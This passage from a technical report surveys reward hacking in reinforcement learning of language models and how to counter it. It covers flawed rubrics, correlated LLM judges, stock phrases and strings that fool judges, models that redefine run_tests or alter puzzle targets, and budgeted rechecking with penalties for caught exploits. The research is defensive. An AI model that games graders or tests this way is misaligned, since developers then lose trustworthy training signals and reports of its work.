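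Beyond a certain quality, a more expensive judge may not grade any better. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using a score that averages accuracy on met and unmet criteria (macro-F1). GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 out of 100, the three frontier models between 79 and 81, and GPT-4o-mini 76 on medical and 75 on science questions. GPT-OSS-20B came close to GPT-OSS-120B in the comparison with the frontier panel, so it might be better value, but the study didn't use it to train a model. The study also ran each training setting only once.

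### Why a better judge cannot mend a bad rubric

Even a judge that makes no mistakes only computes the score that the rubric defines. Suppose a rubric has 26 equally weighted criteria, each naming something the response should contain. Adding two of the listed items to a response raises its score by 2/26, or 7.7 points out of 100. If the response also adds three false statements and no criterion covers false statements, it loses nothing. A more accurate judge would credit the two items more reliably but still wouldn't penalize the false statements.

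The rubrics in this experiment were close to that case. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on things a response should contain, and 8.6% was on faults it should avoid or claims the judge should verify. During training with the strong judge, the model went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, and from 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%. Its medical responses became 2.8 times as long.

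The three frontier models then compared responses from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a scale of one to seven, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. The stronger judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality compared with GPT-4o-mini. Model judges may undervalue long answers, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but the drop in factual correctness is harder to explain as a stylistic preference.

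A developer pays for the rubric once per task, as part of *b*, and for the judge on every rollout. A better rubric also makes grading easier. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and in 32.9% of them the criterion required two things but the judge accepted just one. The cheap judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Splitting such criteria when writing the rubric might therefore help with either judge, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

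Gupta and Joshi cite two results on how rubric quality affects training. Models trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, and those trained with rubrics based on one scored 35.9. Leaving out criteria lowered scores gradually, while reversing the meaning of criteria cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9.

A weighted average can give a high score to a document that gets a central fact wrong, whether a model or a program does the grading. Shi and colleagues took 38 office tasks, changed the most important number in each reference document, and ran the documents through graders that coding models had written from rubrics. No grader failed a corrupted document. Twenty-five gave full marks, and the other 13 detected the error but deducted only 0.4% to 10.7% of the score because it was one item among many. Their remedy is a separate pass-or-fail check on the central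 facts, with the weighted score applied only to documents that pass. This also saves compute, because a program can often do the check.

The judge also has to receive the evidence. On a financial memo, Shi and colleagues' judge gave the reference answer only 0.5 because the software that prepared the document left out the charts. The judge still gave credit for the criteria about the charts, although its output noted that it could not verify them. Passing the charts through a vision model raised the reference answer's score to 0.98 and revealed that a bar in a frontier model's chart pointed the wrong way. The vision step adds tokens to every grading, but a larger judge reading the same incomplete text would not have found the error.

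### Combining several judges

Developers who worry that a model will fool a single judge can average the scores of several. The idea comes from work on reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict how highly people would rate a response. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained small reward models on labels from a larger one that stood in for human judgment. As training against a small model continued, that model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose and then fell. The fall came later when the reward model being trained against was bigger.

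Coste and colleagues tried ensembles of reward models as a remedy in 2023, using three rules for combining scores.

- The mean adds up the scores and divides by their number.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score.
- The variance-penalized rule takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance, so that disagreement lowers the reward.

Suppose three judges give an honest response 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, and a response that exploits two of them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Both responses have a mean of 0.67. The worst-case rule, which takes the lowest score, gives the honest response 0.6 and the exploit 0.2. Subtracting the full variance from the mean gives them 0.66 and 0.56. Each rule needs all three scores, so they all take the same compute to run. The worst-case rule protects best, but it also lets a single overly strict judge decide the reward for honest work. If the exploit works on all three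 judges and each gives it 0.9, every rule returns 0.9.

Coste and colleagues found that the two cautious rules reduced over-optimization, and that combining them with a small KL penalty prevented it in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), found that ensembles helped more when their members were pretrained separately than when only the final training differed. Some exploits survived even then, because all the members made similar mistakes.

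Ramé and colleagues proposed a version that takes less compute in *WARM* (2024). They trained several reward models from the same starting point and averaged their parameters into one model, so the developer needs several training runs but only one grading per rollout. This works only for judges that the developer trains, because nobody can average the parameters of two commercial models with different designs.

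Asking the same judge several times is a weaker form of ensemble. The judge in Shi et al. gave three identical copies of one output scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. Averaging repeated calls reduces this random variation but doesn't correct the judge's consistent mistakes.

### How many votes nine judges are worth

Similar mistakes make additional judges less valuable, and a standard formula measures by how much. If the errors of *n* judges all have the same variance σ² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is

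σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

Independent judges would reach the same variance with fewer members, namely

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Every judge counts fully when *r* = 0, but any number of judges counts as one when *r* = 1. For any *r* above 0, the effective number of judges approaches 1/*r* as *n* grows and never exceeds it.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven developers. He recorded which of 1,000 items each judge got wrong, and *r* is the average correlation between these records over all 36 pairs of judges. In three of the four tests, the judges decide how two short texts relate, and the majority answer from 100 people counts as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, they decide which of two responses is better.

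| Test | *r* | Effective votes of nine judges | Ceiling (1/*r*) | Majority vote, % right | Best single judge, % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.6 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 2.8 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 3.0 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 2.3 | 92.7 | 95.5 |

For the 320 gradings in the earlier example, three large judges cost $25.92 and are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes at the MNLI correlation. Using nine judges raises the cost by about $52, to $77.76, but adds only half a vote, for a total of 2.2.

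Choosing judges from different developers hardly makes them more independent. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.44 between two models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. More complex vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, apart from one unstable method that did better on one test and worse on another.

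A majority vote did worse than the best judge on three of the four tests and matched it on the fourth. Finding the best judge requires few labeled examples. Labeling 200 items is enough to tell apart judges whose accuracy differs by about eight points, and it costs $2,000 if a person needs five minutes per item at $120 an hour. A second large judge would add $27,000 to a run with a million gradings.

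These tests are short classification problems, some so ambiguous that people disagree about them, and Kohli warns that the correlation may differ for long answers or code. Gupta and Joshi mention a method that models the correlation between judges. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks and blocked two known universal exploits. Neither that method nor Kohli's panel has been used in a training run.

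Correlation also weakens the worst-case rule. Suppose each of two judges accepts 10% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of right ones, and the developer pays the reward only if both accept. Independent judges would both accept a wrong attempt 1% of the time. With a correlation *r* between their errors, the rate is

0.10² + *r* × 0.10 × 0.90

which is 4.5% when *r* is 0.39. At the same time, the share of right attempts that at least one judge rejects rises from 10% to 15.5%. J is 0.80 with one judge and still 0.80 with two, at twice the price. The second judge has only exchanged false positives for false negatives. That exchange is worth paying for on tasks the model rarely solves, where false positives do more harm than J implies, and against exploits that fool just one of the two. Elsewhere it buys little.

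### Retraining a judge on its own exploits

Instead of adding judges, a developer can search for responses that fool the judge and train it to reject them. Large judges still need this training. In tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases as correct answers 80.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B did so 66.8% of the time, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. In one training run, 94% of the outputs from the model being trained became a single stock phrase of this kind.

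In another study that Gupta and Joshi summarize, Li, Wu and Liu searched a judge's own likely outputs for short strings that changed its verdict from no to yes, then fine-tuned the judge to reject responses that contained them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused on two sets of problems. Another search then found new strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

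The result resembles the repair of program graders, where attacks without access to the code became rare but attacks that used more information kept working. The models in training did not find the new strings often enough to collapse, but these runs cover only one pairing of trained model and judge. A stronger model, or one trained for longer, might find them.

Retraining has the advantage that its cost is part of *F*, which all tasks share. If one round of searching and fine-tuning takes 500 GPU-hours, a generous assumption, it costs $1,000, or 8 cents for each of the 12,519 medical questions. A second large judge would add $2.16 per question over the same run. Ten rounds of retraining would cost less than half as much as that judge.

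Judges that only output a score may need fewer rounds. Gupta and Joshi report that simple patterns fooled judges that write out their verdict in up to 77.9% of cases, while score-only judges withstood them. In training, the model exploited a judge that wrote out its verdict but not a score-only judge.

Judges can also have preferences that a search for odd strings won't find. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such preferences by adding 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen trait, such as self-praise or a certain tone. They then trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of open-ended tasks. The model learned to exploit six of the eight combinations of trait and task set. According to Gupta and Joshi, this took between 68 and 478 steps, so a short trial run would have missed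 the slower ones. In the other two combinations, the trait was probably too rare in ordinary responses for the model to come across it. A language model that read only the training logs, without access to the judge, flagged all six exploited runs. This kind of review requires one long reading per run instead of another grading per rollout.

A stronger judge isn't always a reliable reference for these checks. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models learned to exploit judges of every size that gave verdicts without reasoning. When the training judge did reason, the trained model's responses also fooled the stronger judge meant to supply the true score, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. A developer who relies on a frontier model to check that training went well should also have people read a sample of the responses.

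## Spending a limited number of strong checks during training

Many tasks have a check that developers would trust, such as a software project's full test suite, a frontier judge or an expert's reading, but it costs too much to run on every rollout. Developers usually run a weak check on every rollout and the strong check on some of those that the weak one accepts. They then have to decide which accepted rollouts to recheck, and what reward to give an exploit that the strong check catches.

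*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that answers both questions for GRPO. (This is a different team from Li, Pandey and Chen, who wrote *Wrong the Same Way*.) The rule works as follows at each training step.

1. The weak check grades every attempt, and the software sorts the groups by how many attempts it accepted, fewest first. Groups with no accepted attempts drop out.
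2. The strong check goes through the groups in that order and rechecks every accepted attempt in each one. It stops after a fixed share of the step's accepted attempts, such as a third. If the next group is too big for the remaining budget, chance decides whether to recheck it, so that spending matches the budget on average.
3. Each caught exploit gets a reward below that of an ordinary failure, and GRPO computes the advantages from the corrected rewards.

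### What a caught exploit should earn

The obvious choice is to give a caught exploit the same reward as an ordinary failure, since a perfect grader would have done so. In the LeetCode setting that Li and colleagues used, a program that passes the weak check earns 3.5, and one that compiles but fails earns 0.5. The table shows the advantages in a group of four exploits and 12 such failures when the strong check catches none or all of the exploits.

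| Reward for the four exploits | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (not caught) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

With the failure reward, all 16 attempts earn the same, so the model learns nothing from the group. Exploits in groups that nobody rechecked still have a positive advantage, so overall the model keeps moving toward the exploit. If a pass earns *a* and a failure earns *b*, the reflected penalty is 2*b* − *a*, which is as far below *b* as *a* is above it. This penalty turns the push toward the exploit into an equal push away from it.

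GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so any reward below 0.5 has the same effect in this group. A penalty of −0.25 also removed the exploits in a single run. A partial discount does not work, because a caught exploit that earned 2.0 would still score higher than the failures and keep its advantage of +1.68.

The penalty matters most when the developer can afford few checks. Suppose that every accepted attempt in a group is an exploit with advantage *A*, and that the developer rechecks a random share *p* of such groups. The average push toward the exploit is then

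- (1 − *p*) × *A* with the failure reward
- (1 − 2*p*) × *A* with the reflected penalty

The failure reward can never make the push toward the exploit negative, and the reflected penalty does so only if *p*, the share of groups rechecked, is above one half. With a third of the groups rechecked, the reflected penalty leaves about a third of the push.

Groups that contain honest solutions are easier to correct, because an honest solution scores above a caught exploit even with the failure reward. This may be why Li and colleagues had partial success with the failure reward when they rechecked every accepted attempt. In their three runs, exploits made up 1.4%, 8.4% and 21.1% of rollouts in the last 10 of 40 training steps. With the reflected penalty, they found none in any of the three.

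### Which groups to recheck first

In a group of 16 with *k* accepted attempts, where the rest all get the same failure reward, each accepted attempt has an advantage of

√(15 × (16 − *k*) / (16 × *k*))

For *k* = 4 this gives 1.68. The earlier example had 1.73 because it used a slightly different formula for the standard deviation. The next table assumes that all accepted attempts are exploits and that the reflected penalty applies to those the strong check catches.

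| Accepted attempts | Advantage of each exploit | Total push toward exploits | Change in the total per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 7.50 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 6.71 | 3.35 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 6.71 | 1.12 |

The groups with 4 and 12 exploits push the model equally hard, but the larger group takes three times as many checks to correct.

Suppose a training step has one group of each kind, with 17 exploits in total, and a budget of five checks. Before any rechecking, the total push toward exploits is 17.2. Rechecking the two smaller groups changes it to −3.75, so the step moves the model away from exploits. If each group instead has a 5 in 17 chance of a recheck, the average push is +7.1, which is still toward exploits.

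Groups with few passes also tend to contain more exploits per accepted attempt, probably because honest solutions are rarer on hard tasks. In the first five steps of the LeetCode runs, 55% to 63% of the rechecks caught an exploit when Li and colleagues started with the groups with the fewest passes, compared with 44% to 46% when they took the groups in random order.

They also prove that this order minimizes the total push toward exploits if the rule looks only at the number of passes, rechecks whole groups and gives every caught exploit the same reward. The value of a check must also not rise with the number of passes. The argument is the same as for packing a bag of limited capacity, where it is best to start with whatever is worth most per kilogram. The theorem covers only a single step, though, and doesn't directly show how a model behaves after 40 steps.

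### Results on two small models

For the first test, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with the run_tests loophole. The strong check was each problem's real test suite. Every run started from a model that already used the exploit in 24.2% of rollouts and continued for 40 steps. The budget allowed strong checks on 33% of accepted attempts, and the penalty was the reflected one. The table gives the range over three runs, except for the setting without rechecks, which was run once.

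| Rechecking rule | Exploits in the last 10 steps, % of rollouts | Strong checks used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 0 |
| Single attempts at random | 45.6–55.8 | about 2,700 on average |
| Whole groups in random order | 36.3–51.7 | 2,451–2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.0–0.2 | 1,314–1,385 |

The successful rule used about half as many checks because the budget is a share of the accepted attempts. As the exploits disappeared, fewer attempts passed, so there were fewer to recheck.

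After training with groups rechecked in random order, 49% to 62% of the model's answers to held-out problems were exploits, compared with at most 0.3% under the low-pass rule. The two versions solved about the same share of these problems. In this setting, using the strong checks under the low-pass rule nearly eliminated exploits, without a measurable gain in programming ability.

The second test used the Countdown puzzle, where the model can change the target number in its own solution file. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with groups of eight and a budget of 28%, starting from a model that used the exploit in 25.4% of rollouts. In a single pair of runs, the final exploit rate was 50.1% with random group order and 0.08% with the low-pass rule. Here the model trained with the low-pass rule also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the held-out problems.

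Over three runs, the low-pass rule used 28% as many checks as rechecking every accepted attempt, and its accuracy on held-out problems was between 2.1 points lower and 2.2 points higher. In the pair of runs with published counts, it used 1,403 checks instead of 5,089.

Both tests used small models in short runs that began after the exploit had taken hold, so they don't show whether it would return in a longer run. The strong checks were also programs that needed little compute, so Li and colleagues could run them on every attempt to measure the exploit rates. Nobody has yet tested the rule with a strong check as expensive or as fallible as a frontier judge or a human expert.

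### How small the budget can be

On LeetCode, a budget of strong checks for 20% of accepted attempts still removed the exploits in two runs, using 61% to 63% as many checks as the 33% budget. At 10%, the low-pass rule failed because it rechecked too few groups to outweigh the unchecked ones, and exploits ended at 40% and 45% of rollouts.

There are two ways to make a few checks count for more. One is to amplify the change in the rechecked groups' advantages. In a single run with a 10% budget, multiplying that change by 3.1 removed the exploits with a third of the checks that the 33% budget had needed. The other is to make the penalty harsher, which worked less well. A penalty of −11.5 at a 10% budget held exploits to 2% about halfway through the run, but they rose to about 10% by the end and kept rising when Li and colleagues continued training. Group normalization limits how far below zero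 an advantage can go, so beyond a certain point a larger penalty adds little.

Rechecking is less effective when it starts late. In another pair of runs, Li and colleagues began rechecking 40 steps later with a 20% budget, and the low-pass rule ended with exploits in 31% of rollouts. They don't say why, but one reason may be that as an exploit spreads, more of its uses fall in groups with many passes, where each check is less useful. In their LeetCode runs with the failure reward, the share of exploits in groups with at least 12 accepted attempts rose from about half to over 80%.

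Before training, a developer can estimate whether a budget of strong checks is large enough. The developer samples a model snapshot's attempts on about 1,000 tasks, runs the strong check on every accepted attempt, and calculates whether the planned rule would push the model toward or away from exploits. The direction of this push gave the right prediction in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which Li and colleagues had recorded the prediction in advance.

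The size of the predicted push was less informative. A more complicated rule had a stronger predicted push away from exploits than the low-pass rule, but it ended with exploits in 48% of rollouts, compared with 31% for the low-pass rule.

The forecast itself requires many strong checks. One Countdown panel of 1,000 groups contained 5,250 accepted attempts, almost four times as many as the low-pass rule rechecked in a whole run. The forecast is worthwhile only if the training run is much longer than 40 steps or a much smaller panel is good enough, which Li and colleagues didn't test.

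At the main budgets, the low-pass rule rechecked 13% to 14% of all rollouts. At that rate, the one-dollar check would add about $700,000 to DeepSeek-AI's run instead of $5.3 million. This assumes that the same share of attempts passes and that one budget works for the whole run.

Better information about where the exploits are would save more checks. Li and colleagues tested a selection rule that used the strong verdicts in advance. It removed the exploits with 648 checks instead of 1,403, mainly by skipping groups that had nothing to correct. Developers don't have those verdicts in advance, but a detector that takes little compute and rules out some groups could avoid some of the same checks.

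Another obvious way to save money is to train only on the rechecked groups. In one Countdown run, this suppressed exploits equally well, but the answers grew much longer, and 34.4% of those on held-out problems gave no result, almost always because they hit the length limit. The developer would also have paid for the rollouts that training ignored.

### Corrections that are right on average

The low-pass rule is biased because it mostly leaves groups with many passes uncorrected. Statisticians have a standard remedy, called inverse-propensity weighting, which checks items at random and gives each one that is checked extra weight to represent the ones that are not. With a 28% chance of a recheck and Countdown's pass reward of 1.2, a caught exploit gets a reward of

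1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2) / 0.28 = −5.94

Averaged over checked and unchecked attempts, an exploit earns the reflected penalty of −0.8, as it would if the strong check ran on everything.

This method has to omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group of eight with four exploits and four failures, where the strong check catches one exploit, that exploit's reward of −5.94 lowers the average and inflates the standard deviation. Its advantage is −2.42, but each uncaught exploit gets +0.59 and even the failures get +0.17. In one run with normalization, exploits made up 19.1% of rollouts at the end.

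Without normalization, the method brought exploits below 1%, but the models' solve rate on held-out problems was 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than with the low-pass rule.

According to Li and colleagues, the blog post *Audit the group, not the patch* (Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, 2026) proposes a correction that works with normalization. The method rechecks whole groups at random, computes their normalized advantages before and after the recheck, and divides the change by the group's chance of being rechecked. At a 28% chance, this multiplies the change by about 3.6. In Li and colleagues' Countdown runs, the method reduced exploits to between 0.35% and 2.2% of rollouts, but accuracy on held-out problems was 8.0 to 11.5 points lower than with the low-pass rule.

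This correction equals the full recheck on average, and the full recheck did about as well as the low-pass rule, so the loss must come from the correction's randomness. Li and colleagues haven't identified which part of the randomness causes it.

Sakib and colleagues recommend concentrating strong checks on groups with many accepted attempts, the opposite of the low-pass rule. They had a different goal, which was to accurately estimate the advantages that running the full test suite on every attempt would have given. Favoring groups with many passes made that estimate less noisy. They used stored attempts by coding agents and trained no model.

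That advice may not carry over to other task sets, even for someone with the same goal. On Countdown, Li and colleagues chose recheck probabilities to reduce the noise of the same correction, and these were higher for groups with few passes. In one run, training with these probabilities recovered 6.8 points of accuracy and came within 1.2 points of the low-pass rule. They chose the probabilities using the panel's 5,250 strong checks, which they did not count toward the budget. Which groups give the least noisy estimate probably depends on where a task set's exploits are.

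### Rationing checks by coverage, step or task

A share of rechecked attempts, such as a quarter, can mean two things. The strong check may run on a random quarter of the attempts, so every exploit has some chance of being caught. Or it may detect only a quarter of the exploits, however often it runs.

Moya and colleagues tested both with a different correction. They estimate which change to the model's parameters would reduce the caught exploits, remove the part that would slow the pass rate's growth, and add the rest to the normal update. The pass rate keeps rising at the same speed, so any share that the exploits lose goes to right answers.

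In their experiment with Qwen2-0.5B, the model got only 2.2% of answers right after ordinary training. They also trained it while rechecking each accepted answer with a fixed probability. Over five runs, it averaged 97.2% right answers when they rechecked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they rechecked a quarter of them.

Limited coverage did more damage. Moya and colleagues ran simulations in which small models chose from a fixed list of responses, and they decided in advance which responses the strong check would cover, from none to all. In the version with a neural network, exploits remained common when coverage was low and almost disappeared as it rose. If a strong check can't recognize some exploits, running it more often won't catch them, so the money is better spent on improving the check.

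Moya and colleagues' correction did not transfer well to Countdown. The original version ruined the model within one step, and an adapted version ended with exploits in 64.8% of rollouts. Li and colleagues point out that the correction leaves the exploit's reward in place, so every update still reinforces the exploit. They had to change the method and ran it only once, so this is weak evidence against the original.

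Another option is to run the strong check on everything, but only at some training steps. If the model changes little between steps, this is equivalent to random rechecking over time. In a group where only exploits pass, applying the reflected penalty at every second step would cancel the push toward the exploit, and applying it at every tenth step would leave 80% of that push.

With the failure reward, an exploit would earn full reward half the time if the strong check ran every second step and 90% of the time if it ran every tenth. Egashira and colleagues' models did not learn an exploit that worked half the time but slowly learned one that worked 80% of the time, so a strong check every tenth step would probably be too rare, even on easy tasks.

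Rechecking the same tasks throughout training works well if the exploits are concentrated in them. The figures from Zhang's Python experiment imply that the flagged tasks produced about 30% of the rewarded attempts but about 90% of the wrong ones. Rechecking only these tasks would find three times as many wrong attempts per check as rechecking at random. But the scattered bugs in that experiment did almost no harm to the trained model, so the checks would have helped very little.

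Always running the strong check on the same tasks is a poor defense against an exploit that works on every task. If the check covers a chosen 20% of tasks and gives caught exploits the failure reward, the exploit still works on the other 80%. By the rule of thumb from *Wrong the Same Way*, it would tend to spread until the model passes more than 80% of the time. Choosing new groups at every step, as the low-pass rule does, also makes it harder for the model to learn which tasks are safe to cheat on.

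### When the strong check is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the strong check is always right. If it wrongly rejects an honest solution, the reflected penalty does more harm than the failure reward. When a group of 16 contains only one honest solution, that solution normally has an advantage of +3.75. If the strong check rejects it, the failure reward reduces the advantage to zero, but the reflected penalty makes it −3.75, which trains the model away from a correct solution.

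The low-pass rule makes this worse, because it rechecks groups with a single accepted attempt before others, and on hard tasks that attempt may be a rare success. Strong checks are also less reliable on hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based grader that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter.

Test suites can have the same fault. With Zhang's larger test set as the strong check, about half of the reflected penalties would fall on programs that didn't deserve them. Before using the penalty, a developer should hand-check some of the attempts that the weak check accepts and the strong one rejects. Checking 100 of them at five minutes each and $120 an hour costs $1,000. If many are honest, the failure reward is safer, although it needs more checks to stop an exploit.

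A strong check that wrongly accepts some exploits is also dangerous because training removes the exploits it catches, while those it misses keep earning full reward. Li and colleagues warn that this would push the model toward the exploits the check misses. The measured exploit rate would still fall, because the strong check is also used to measure it.

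## More tasks or better-checked tasks

Audits, repairs and strong checks take money that could have bought more tasks. Whether they are worth it depends mostly on how much compute the developer uses to train on each task, and estimates of that amount differ by a factor of more than 100.

### Counting sound tasks

Suppose a developer has a budget *B* and spends *b* on building each task, *x* on checking it and *t* on the compute for training on it, including the grading. The budget then covers

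*N* = *B* / (*b* + *x* + *t*)

tasks. If a share *h* of them is still exploitable after the checks, *N* × (1 − *h*) are sound.

Assume that a task costs $500 to build, that 25% of unchecked tasks are exploitable, and that $100 of checking per task lowers that share to 10%. If training compute were free, $500,000 would buy 1,000 unchecked tasks or 833 checked ones. Both plans would yield about 750 tasks that aren't exploitable.

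Suppose each task also needs $2,400 of training compute and the budget rises to $3 million. The developer can then afford 1,034 unchecked tasks at $2,900 each, of which 776 are sound, or 1,000 checked tasks at $3,000 each, of which 900 are sound. Checking now adds only 3% to the cost of a task, while an exploitable task wastes compute as well as its building cost.

In general, checking yields more sound tasks as long as

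*x* < (*b* + *t*) × (*h*₀ − *h*₁) / (1 − *h*₀)

where *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the exploitable shares before and after. For a drop from 25% to 10%, the last factor is 0.2, so the check is worth up to a fifth of everything else the task costs. That is $100 without training compute and $580 with it.

The formula can also help estimate how much to spend on checking. Suppose each $100 removes 60% of the remaining exploitable tasks. The number of sound tasks is then highest with about $44 of checking per task when compute is free, $218 when it costs $2,400, and $442 when it costs $24,000. A tenfold increase in compute cost only roughly doubles the best checking budget, because each additional $100 of checking removes fewer exploitable tasks. The gains from real repairs may level off sooner, as they did on Terminal Bench.

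### What an exploitable task does to the model

An exploitable task may still teach the model something, or it may do harm, but counting only sound tasks gives it a value of zero. The next table includes a value per exploitable task, measured in sound tasks. A value of −1 means one exploitable task cancels out the benefit of one sound task.

| Value of an exploitable task | $500,000, free compute, unchecked | $500,000, free compute, checked | $3 million, $2,400 compute, unchecked | $3 million, $2,400 compute, checked |
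|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 833 | 1,034 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 875 | 792 | 905 | 950 |
| 0 | 750 | 750 | 776 | 900 |
| −1 | 500 | 667 | 517 | 800 |
| −3 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 600 |

If compute is free, the two plans are equally good when an exploitable task is worth nothing, so checking is better if exploitable tasks do even slight harm. If compute costs $2,400 per task, checking is better unless an exploitable task is worth at least 78% as much as a sound one.

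Based on the evidence on tolerable shares, some tasks belong at the top of this table and others near the bottom. Scattered gaps in the tests barely hurt Zhang's small models, so tasks with those gaps were worth nearly as much as sound ones. An exploit shared by many tasks, such as redefining run_tests, does far more harm, and the harm doesn't grow in proportion to the number of tasks. If 25% of tasks accept one exploit and the model passes 15% of the time, checks that lower the share to 10% would bring it below the pass rate. By the rule of thumb from *Wrong the Same Way*, that could stop the exploit from spreading at all, so the table would understate the value of those checks.

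### Repairing or discarding

The developer can also discard exploitable tasks before training. Suppose a $20 audit finds 60% of them. Of every 100 tasks built, 85 remain after discarding, and 75 of those are sound. The $3 million then buys 879 sound tasks, compared with 900 from the $100 check that repairs exploitable tasks.

Whether to repair or discard a task depends on what a replacement costs. Building and auditing a new task costs $520, and only three-quarters of new tasks are sound, so each additional sound task costs $520 / 0.75, or about $693. The audit misses some exploitable tasks, and training on those adds about $320 at the higher compute cost. A repair that works is worth making if it costs less than this total, about $1,013. If a task costs only $1 to build, the $693 falls to $28, and few repairs by people cost that little.

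Discarding tasks that fail checks can still make each remaining task cost much more than generating one. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can work out what other agents know, reports that generating a task cost $0.74, but each task that passed its checks cost $9.70 because the pipeline made about 13 attempts for every task it kept.

In a larger project, described in *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) spent $891,000 turning changes to public code repositories into 45,320 programming environments, or about $20 each. They then spent $576,000 having models attempt the tasks and filtering out those that were unsolvable or too easy. About 9,000 environments remained, at a total cost of about $163 each. Searching for exploits would have cost extra, since the filtering was based on difficulty. An audit can also skew the difficulty of the remaining tasks, since it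 tends to flag ones that models pass easily.

### The case for few, costly tasks

Erdil and colleagues argue for spending more on each task because of the compute that training consumes. They start from 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each and the $15 per million output tokens that the developer xAI charged for its model Grok 4. They treat this price as the opportunity cost, since the company could have sold the same compute to customers. One training run then costs

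64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

per task. If research and production runs use the task five times in all, its lifetime compute comes to $2,400.

They then argue that data and compute are complements, so spending far too little on one wastes much of the other. They conclude that paying $100 for a task that consumes $2,400 of compute would make little sense, and that spending on tasks should rise in proportion to spending on compute.

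The count of sound tasks supports only part of this. It favors more checking as compute gets more expensive, but the best checking budget grew much more slowly than compute did. Proportional spending makes sense only if more expensive tasks also teach the model more, for example by covering skills that cheap tasks miss. Erdil and colleagues assert that they do but give no measurements, and their company, Mechanize, has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

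Some of the inputs look high. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for the following year. In August 2025, their estimate for frontier tasks was about 100,000 tokens, which gives $480 over five runs and matches their advice not to spend much less than $500 per task. They attribute the 64 attempts to the training of DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-AI reports 16 per question. Using 16 attempts would cut the $480 to $120 and the $2,400 to $600.

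Their forecast of a few thousand dollars per task had not come true when Barber and Denain did their interviews, but the year was not yet over. Total spending on environments also looks small next to spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. The comparison is loose because the figures are for different companies and research compute covers much more than reinforcement learning.

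### How much compute a task uses

*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a blog post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, accepts that spending on a task could reasonably be within a factor of ten of the cost of the compute used to train on it. But it estimates that this compute costs only $10 to $1,000 for a hard programming task, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's figures imply $7.50 per rollout.

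Critics of the forecast gave several reasons for the gap. The price of a model's output includes a markup over the cost of compute, possibly threefold. Companies also train on many smaller tasks, so the average rollout is cheaper than the hardest ones. And companies have an established process for buying more compute, but good tasks are hard to buy quickly in large numbers. One critic therefore expected spending on environments to stay at around a tenth of spending on training compute.

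A commenter on the Redwood Research post argued instead that its estimate was 10 to 100 times too low, because a run might have 100 steps of 100 rollouts each. But that appears to be the total for a whole run, and a run's rollouts are spread over many tasks.

Xiaomi's published figures provide a check on these guesses. The company spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two *MiMo-V2.6* models and $0.9 million for the smaller one. Each step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each, and an attempt averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. At Mechanize's $15 per million tokens, the 16 attempts at a task would cost about $31. For the larger model, producing the rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating the model for 43.5%, and grading for 12.7%, or about $330,000. This run took place more than a year after Mechanize's forecast, and its attempts were still far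 shorter than 500,000 tokens. The leading closed developers may use longer attempts.

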